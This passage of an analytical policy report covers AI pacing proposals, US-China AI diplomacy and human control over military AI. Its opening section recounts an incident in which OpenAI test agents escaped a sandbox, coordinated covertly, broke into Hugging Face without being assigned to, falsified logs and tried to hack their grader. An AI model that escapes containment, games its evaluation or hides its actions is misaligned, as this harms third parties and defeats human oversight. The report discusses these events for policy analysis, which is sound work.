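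### The break-in at Hugging Face

In spring and summer 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards in its commercial products to see how far the models could go, and it meant to keep them in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, and Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, summarise the company's report on what happened:

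- By May 26, the models had used a software flaw to reach the open internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed.
- From July 11 to 13, agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after.
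- On August 26, OpenAI published its report.

The agents coordinated without human direction. They used an internal system for distributing software packages as a message board to share technical information. Once online, they found exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. They did much of the work within 13 hours. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work. OpenAI had trained this research model to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents.

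OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Amodei gives a more alarming account, emphasising that the agents attacked targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

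That forecast extrapolates far from one incident, in which OpenAI had told its models to hack and had removed their safeguards. But it had not told them to hack Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. The break-in was also a failure of supervision. OpenAI's team saw models on the internet more than six weeks before the attack began, and the company conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Slower development would give such a team more time, but someone would still have to act on what the team saw.

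### The petition and the resignations

In July, employees of frontier AI companies had already asked for help in slowing down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories from these companies, and Amodei borrowed its title for his own plan. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to be the only one to slow down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

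The petition's signatories wanted the means to slow development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them commented that a slowdown works only if it is international and that a bad one could make things worse. Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must slow the pace now.

By then two Anthropic employees had resigned. Jon Benton left around the end of August and criticised AI companies for "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, a scientist, resigned shortly before the essay appeared and warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Members of Congress called for new rules after their warnings. Amodei does not list the resignations among his reasons, but they made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent.

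### Evaluators, common standards and a global agreement

Under Amodei's plan, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which can overlap.

Each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. An evaluator with that access at OpenAI in late May could have learned of the escape when the internal team did.

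A company can give outside evaluators access without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei promised "permanent" access in a post on X, which Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reproduces. If its rivals refused, Anthropic would lose little, since evaluators would take up some staff time and reduce its secrecy somewhat but wouldn't slow it much. The plan would be much weaker, though, because it relies on evaluators to verify promises to slow down, and nobody could check the companies that kept them out. Amodei therefore wants governments to require the others to match Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, which is somewhat generous because those supervisors have a regulator's legal powers and METR has none.

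**Democratic coordination** would have frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The obvious difficulty is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. If one large developer stayed out, the others would lose customers to it, and it would then produce the most advanced models.

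**Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and have to find ways to verify it. Companies can do very little about this step. If China stayed out, any slowdown in the democracies would have to end before Chinese developers caught up.

The American lead in released models is only a few months, so an agreement among American companies alone would provide a small part of the year or two Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from China's agreement or a longer American lead.

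### What the other laboratories supported

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on X that he agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and that his company had been discussing the subject at length. He also said OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his July proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

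Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and reposted his idea that developers should let competitors examine their models before release. But he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The four men agreed on less than the headlines implied. Altman made a definite promise only on evaluators. Hassabis supported something close to Amodei's common standards. Musk's version would not change the pace of development, and it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, where an unreleased model carried out most of the attack.

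### If China does not slow down

On September 13, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. In the essay, he wrote that China taking the lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else. He also wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

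Amodei's answer to the dilemma was to hold China back in the meantime. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to crack down on chip smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times) quotes his belief that these measures, done well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

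The plan needs these measures because the current lead is too short to allow an extra year of safety work. But trying to lengthen the lead makes China's agreement less likely. In comments to KPBS, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the computing power it needs for frontier models.

Salib (2026) offers a partial answer in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He argues that China will refuse any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling China's development to get a mutual deal. Salib treats the restrictions as negotiable, whereas Amodei wants them in place for the three to five years he considers geopolitically most important, which gives Chinese officials little reason to think they could negotiate an end to them.

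In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, much as Amodei had asked. The rule had other causes, so it does not prove his influence. But the US government acted faster on this proposal than on legal cover for a slowdown.

### Trump's replies

Trump responded over two days. On the first, he complained that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. He said "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Reuters dates these remarks to September 14, but he probably made them on Sunday the 13th, the date given by Exame, which had already reported them early on the 14th.

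On Monday Trump rejected calls for the government to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also claimed that the industry was already regulated and that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). His June testing order, however, was voluntary.

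In Kelly and Feng (2026), *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, the NPR correspondent Emily Feng describes the people and interests behind this position. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has urged Trump to speed up AI development. David Sacks has dismissed the warnings at length on social media as "doomerism". Feng also says that about $1 trillion of data-centre investment this fiscal year is helping to support the economy during inflation and a war with Iran. Trump and his advisers argue that China might promise restraint and then use the time to get ahead.

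Feng sees a tension in that position because the same White House has approved sales of advanced chips that China could use to catch up. She also doubts that Beijing wants to win whatever the risk. China's planning documents show that it wants to develop AI and apply it quickly, but it has no obvious interest in building a model that could turn on everyone.

Opponents of regulation can fairly reply to Amodei that no law stops Anthropic from slowing down by itself. That is a good objection to a company that wants the government to solve a problem it could solve alone, but it does not answer the proposal for common limits, because the companies would need the government's help to make such an agreement lawful and binding. The safety accord that followed Trump's call for self-policing sets no limit on how fast the companies develop models.

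### Replies from Beijing and Chinese researchers

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. Guo rejected Amodei's warnings about China but left open whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on equal terms.

It is unclear whether the commerce ministry responded to Amodei's essay. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". KPBS reports that the ministry was answering the American agencies' advisory on distillation from the previous week, and that it accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Both accounts may describe the same statement.

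China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own essay on September 13. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, which posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. KPBS reports that he cited the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology. He also wrote that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political and ideological security. Amodei fears a Chinese lead for much the same reason that Chen fears the American one, and neither was reassured by the other country's statements about safety.

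The state-run Global Times was harsher than the foreign ministry. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. It also used the safety argument against Amodei, arguing that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

In a separate report, the newspaper gathered criticism from three Chinese researchers:

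- Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology analyst, saw a contradiction. Amodei accepts that pacing needs China's cooperation, yet he wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models and to widen the American lead.
- Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought he wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which compete with it on cost and performance.
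- Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI in robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that companies gain from making AI sound dangerous. A company that seems to decide a nation's security becomes "strategic infrastructure", with more political weight and a higher valuation.

Xiang identified a real weakness, which Lee and Salib also raise. The commercial motive is plausible, since limits on Chinese competitors would help Anthropic sell Claude. But the danger could be real even if Anthropic has that motive, and the incident at the centre of Amodei's argument took place at his main rival, which published the details itself. Global Times chose whom to quote, so three researchers who agree with its editorial are weak evidence of what Chinese specialists think in general.

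A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, is more revealing because he was not writing for the state press. The post appeared on September 13 and went viral, and Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make AI calculations run quickly on chips, and he expects AI to match him at this work within six months to a year. He keeps going because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. The American employees had described competitive pressure in very similar terms in July.

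But Liu drew a different conclusion. He wants everyone to have the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply, and he fears a future in which a few companies keep it for a tiny minority. He especially does not want Anthropic to be one of those companies. A slowdown led by Anthropic, with tighter controls on China, would look to him like a step towards that future.

### Promises and conduct

Critics of the companies had plenty to object to before the essay appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy still requires stronger safeguards as models reach certain levels of ability or risk, but without the pause commitments, evaluators who check Anthropic's compliance have less to enforce.

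The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement on November 18 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February change. The signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement.

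The charge is strong on self-improvement. Amodei wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all", and in the same essay that it was starting to happen at Anthropic. The charge is weaker on slowing down, because Anthropic never promised in September to slow down alone. Its call for a coordinated pause is consistent with dropping a unilateral one in February. But without coordination, Anthropic can carry on much as before under its stated principles.

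Both companies have since released new frontier models and held others back. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol about a week later. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on November 24 that each company had internal models far more powerful than its public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its future releases. Anthropic said that it may later slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That second point is right, and it counts against Musk's idea of simply withholding new capabilities.

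The promise about evaluators should be the easiest to check. Outsiders will need to know who the evaluators are, whether they can see models in training, and whether they can publicly report an incident without the company's approval. The White House reportedly asked the companies to make Britain's AISI wait for new models, which suggests that the companies do not fully control which outsiders get access.

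The best available measurement of the pace of frontier development comes from pretraining. On November 22, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how models improve as developers add computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

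METR's result supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up, and would put the start of the acceleration some months before the summer. There is no sign in it that OpenAI has slowed down. But it covers only one company, one kind of text and one stage of training, and much of the period reflects work begun before September, so it is not enough to determine whether the essay changed anything. When OpenAI published the data, it wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If that happens, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would have to begin almost immediately.

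## What Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026

Only governments can take the last step in Amodei's plan, an agreement with China. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They started a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The known texts from the three meetings don't limit what either country's companies may build or how fast.

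### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans, from the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained that China was misusing AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

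The talks probably stalled because each side cared most about a subject the other would not negotiate. Washington treated its chip controls as a national security matter and would not bargain over them, but Beijing saw them as the main AI problem between the two countries. Relations were also getting worse, and in July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

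Biden and Xi had more success in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The commitment required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It covers only the final decision, so it would still be met if a president had only a few minutes to respond to a false warning generated by software. Neither side offered a way to verify that the other was complying.

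Still, it is the only commitment on military AI that the two governments are known to have made to each other in matching written language. It does not appear in the White House's May fact sheet, China's September list of results or the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting.

### The texts from Beijing and Washington

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the American fact sheet on the Beijing summit, covers aircraft, beef, farm goods and rare earths but not AI. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. The AI items the governments announced in September do not include such a protocol. Liu notes that the new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods" and leaves out AI and advanced chips.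 Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

The two governments also disagreed about other results of the May summit. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the White House announced shared positions on Iran's nuclear programme and North Korea's weapons, but that Chinese statements affirmed neither.

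The American and Chinese wording on AI in September was almost the same, which suggests that officials had negotiated it. The American text in the table comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted by The Korea Times, and the Chinese text comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
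| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not on the list, which uses "AI" throughout |

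The governments agreed to establish a channel, but that does not mean one exists. They also agreed to exchange views, which does not commit either government to change anything. China's list did not mention the new name for AI that Xi had supposedly accepted, and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

Trump's remarks left little room for a broader agreement. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he also said he would rather not "open it up" to China because the American lead was at least a year and perhaps two. For released models, the lead was closer to two or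 three months on general tests.

### Who runs the dialogue, and whether it met in November

The first session took place in New York on Sunday, September 20, four days before Xi came to the White House. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Bessent the American one, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The teams were there to negotiate about trade but also discussed AI. China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is why both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, although some press reports described the November session as the first.

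One advantage of putting AI in the trade talks is that Bessent and He meet often and each reports to his president. Another is that Chinese officials can bring up chip controls there, which they could not usefully do in Geneva. But the people who understand the models work elsewhere, in the American testing centre, the intelligence agencies, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the laboratories. The arrangement also ties AI safety to trade relations, which are unstable. In September the two leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily end too.

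Asked on September 28 whether the US-China dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Chinese delegation had made much the same point in Geneva.

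Bessent has described a fuller agenda than the published texts do. In September he mentioned procedures for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a New York speech on November 10, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

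Exchanging testing methods would be difficult for both sides. Washington will not want to explain its classified hacking threshold to Beijing, and China's mostly political test is of little use to an American laboratory. The two countries have more common ground on agents. Chinese officials are drafting a mandatory standard for them, and developers in both countries need to know whether an agent stops when told to, which can be tested without revealing much about how well a model can hack.

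It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Most observers expected it at or around the APEC summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi talked about AI on November 19. That conversation may satisfy the September text, which does not specify who should take part. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate officials' session for November 27 and were still settling its agenda and participants. No account of that session appears to have been published by early December.

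### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments have not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They have not defined an incident either. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

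Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different answers:

- Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
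- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident that affects nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but did not shut down a hospital or cause similar harm, so under a threshold of serious harm, the same break-in at a Chinese company might not have led to a warning. Triolo's trigger would have covered it, but it would also produce many more alerts, and officials who get too many minor ones may stop paying attention.

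Governments can also share information only about incidents they know of. Triolo argues that each country first needs a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and California's law gives companies 15 days to report. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. That rule helps when a Chinese network is attacked, but it was not written for cases where a laboratory's AI agent breaks into another organization's network.

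Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the realistic goal for the next meeting was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

### An unknown agent in a Chinese port

Suppose engineers at a Chinese port find software moving through the network that runs the cranes. It copies passwords, changes its methods when they block it and deletes records of its activity. They trace it to rented servers in the United States. It could belong to an American intelligence agency, a criminal gang or a laboratory that has lost control of a test, and the engineers would see much the same thing in each case.

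An accident of this kind is quite plausible. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but Beijing would have more, since its minister of state security was warning about American AI hacking tools in September.

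The channel would be useful only if US officials knew what had happened. OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face about six days after it ended. With the same delay, Chinese officials would spend nearly a week deciding how to respond while US officials had nothing to tell them. The developer would then have to inform the US government, which no federal law requires, and US officials would have to decide whether to admit to Beijing that an American model was inside a Chinese port.

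If they did, they could send the addresses of the servers, the times of entry, the stolen accounts and instructions for removing the software. Chinese engineers could compare these with their own records and see whether the activity stopped when the developer switched off its servers. This would show that the Americans controlled the servers, but not that the break-in was an accident, because an intelligence agency could supply the same details. Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

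The developer's own records of what it told the agent to do and how the agent got out would be better evidence, but they might expose trade secrets and weaknesses in American security. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

Timing could also help a government convince others that a runaway agent was responsible for a break-in. A spy has no reason to announce a break-in that the victim has not noticed, so an early warning is more believable than an explanation given after discovery. A government that blames a runaway agent only after it is caught may be telling the truth, but every government caught spying will be tempted to say the same. The reporting deadlines therefore matter for trust as well as for limiting the damage, and 15 days is too long.

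The reverse case is harder. If an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model got into an American hospital's network, the developer might have no records, because someone else would have been running the model. Beijing could honestly say it did not know who was responsible, and American officials could not check whether that was true. The channel therefore works much better for closed models on a company's own servers than for open ones.

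### Military crisis communication

China's list from the September summit ends with an agreement that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the Chinese statement light on details. In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

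The two militaries held talks on crisis communication on November 2 and 3. From November 18 to 20, they met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They reviewed how each side had followed the rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, which took place during the Shanghai meeting, does not mention the memorandum.

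These contacts matter for AI even when nobody mentions it. An uncrewed boat that collides with a warship could be an AI incident, a maritime accident or the start of a fight. The trade officials would run one channel for discussing it and the armed forces another, and the governments have not said which they would use.

A channel also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In August 2022, Beijing cut several military contacts in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and restored them only after the California summit more than a year later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have withheld communication when they were angry, which is when it would be needed most. An AI channel that either side can suspend over Taiwan or tariffs would have the same weakness.

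### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington released its new chip rule. The next day Bessent told the business channel CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the interview, in which Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

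- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises differ in scope. "Any military decisions" could include a single shot or the route of a supply truck. "Major military actions" leaves out most of what armies do each day. The last version covers only the launch of an operation, so software could run everything that follows. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

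There is no joint text of the agreement, and VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account, from Xinhua, contains only Xi's general call for the two countries to keep AI under human control and does not mention military decisions.

Trump and Xi probably did say something close to what Bessent described. He travelled with Trump, he runs the AI talks, and the idea fits what both militaries already say about commanders. But Beijing sometimes confirms American accounts only later and in weaker words, and sometimes not at all. After the May summit, the White House reported a shared position on Iran's nuclear programme that Chinese statements did not affirm. By September, China's own list included a softer version, calling on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The list did not include North Korea's weapons, which the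 White House had also reported as common ground.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement may change nothing, because both governments could truthfully say they are keeping it without changing any weapon or order. In June, Trump directed the national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping it "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The *PLA Daily* had said for years that final decisions belong to commanders.

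Trump's wider position is also unclear. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he had opposed "globalist regulation" in his APEC speech that week. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

### What the two governments have supported elsewhere

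China set out what it considers an unacceptable autonomous weapon in a 2022 paper for UN talks in Geneva. These talks, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, work by consensus, so any member can block a result. The paper gives five basic characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
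- **No way to stop it:** once started, nobody can end its mission.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims whatever the conditions, situation or targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expect.

Together, the paper's criteria for unacceptable weapons describe a weapon that no sensible commander would want. A weapon with an off switch would not meet the definition, nor would one that attacks only tanks. The paper calls other systems acceptable, even highly autonomous ones, if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up much that the PLA is trying to buy.

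The United States has not wanted a new treaty either. Under Biden it preferred voluntary principles and recruited other countries to support them. Under Trump it has moved away from those too:

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led declaration on responsible military AI, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join |
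| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| Blueprint for action at the Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, late 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Declaration at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the non-binding declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Nine months later, Bessent presented a similar principle as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. A government may prefer to make such a promise to its main rival rather than to a large group of countries, since only the rival can offer something in return. But the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text, unlike the A Coruña declaration.

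China's record is more consistent than that of the United States, though no more demanding. It speaks in favour of human control but has mostly stayed out of documents that would specify what this means for its own forces. China was arguably the more reluctant of the two in 2024, when the United States still supported such documents, but by 2026 there was little difference between them.

### Human involvement in four hard cases

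**Missile defence.** A warship may have well under a minute between spotting a supersonic missile coming over the horizon and being hit. American Phalanx guns and their Chinese equivalents can therefore find, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched them to that mode. This satisfies Bessent's wording if switching on the automatic mode counts as being "involved", without approving each shot. The guns also fall outside China's definition, because the crew can turn them off.

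Both navies would rightly refuse a stricter rule, because a person approving every shot would often be too late. Human approval also does not prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, partly because crews relied on the system's mistaken identification. Rules for missile defence would be more useful if they limited where and when crews may use the automatic mode and set a standard for how well the system must tell aircraft from missiles.

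Suppose an officer sends 200 drones into an area 20 kilometres wide to destroy air-defence radars. The enemy jams the radio links, so the drones choose their targets themselves. Bessent's last version requires only that a person launch the operation, which the officer did. But the officer did not choose any particular radar, and could not call the drones back if an ambulance parked beside one.

A swarm that nobody can recall has one of the five characteristics in China's definition and arguably two more, lethality and autonomy. It falls outside the definition because it attacks only radars and does not expand its own abilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed limits on the types of target, area, duration and scale of such attacks. These limits suit a swarm better than a requirement for human involvement, because an officer can set them before the link is lost. Directive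 3000.09 already restricts time and area in a similar way, though only for American forces.

A military unit could tell a group of AI agents to break into an enemy's logistics network. A person would approve the mission, and the agents might then find a route through a telephone company, a software supplier and a hospital. OpenAI's agents likewise targeted Hugging Face without anybody telling them to. A small operation that a person approved can therefore become a major one without anybody making a new decision.

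Bessent's wording does not address that kind of growth. China's definition covers weapons with enough force to kill, so it probably would not apply. Intelligence agencies also carry out many such operations, and it is unclear whether the two leaders would call them military. A more useful rule would require new approval before agents enter any network not on an agreed list. But neither government could check whether the other was following it, because both keep these operations secret.

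In one possible case, software gives an officer 300 possible targets and an hour to decide, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The officer approves nearly all of them, and people carry out the strikes. This case satisfies all three of Bessent's versions because a human is involved in every decision. China's definition does not apply because the software is not a weapon.

People may also have the least real control in this case. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system suggested before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts examined targets independently. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody sets clear limits on which decisions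 people must make. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

A rule for this case would have to cover how long an officer has to decide, what evidence the officer sees besides the software's recommendation, and whether rejecting a target carries a penalty. An army could record how often its officers reject targets. If they almost never do, either the software is very good or nobody is checking it, and reviewing a sample of approved targets would help show which. Each military could do this without sharing information with the other, and it would make their promise of human involvement more meaningful.

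## Why restraint looks like a strategic loss

The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen leaves American and Chinese laboratories free to develop AI as fast as they can. Officials in both capitals defend that freedom in much the same way. They argue that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage, that the rival will not stop, and that nobody would notice if it broke a promise to stop, so the country that slows down first loses. This conclusion depends on all three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

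### The American and Chinese versions

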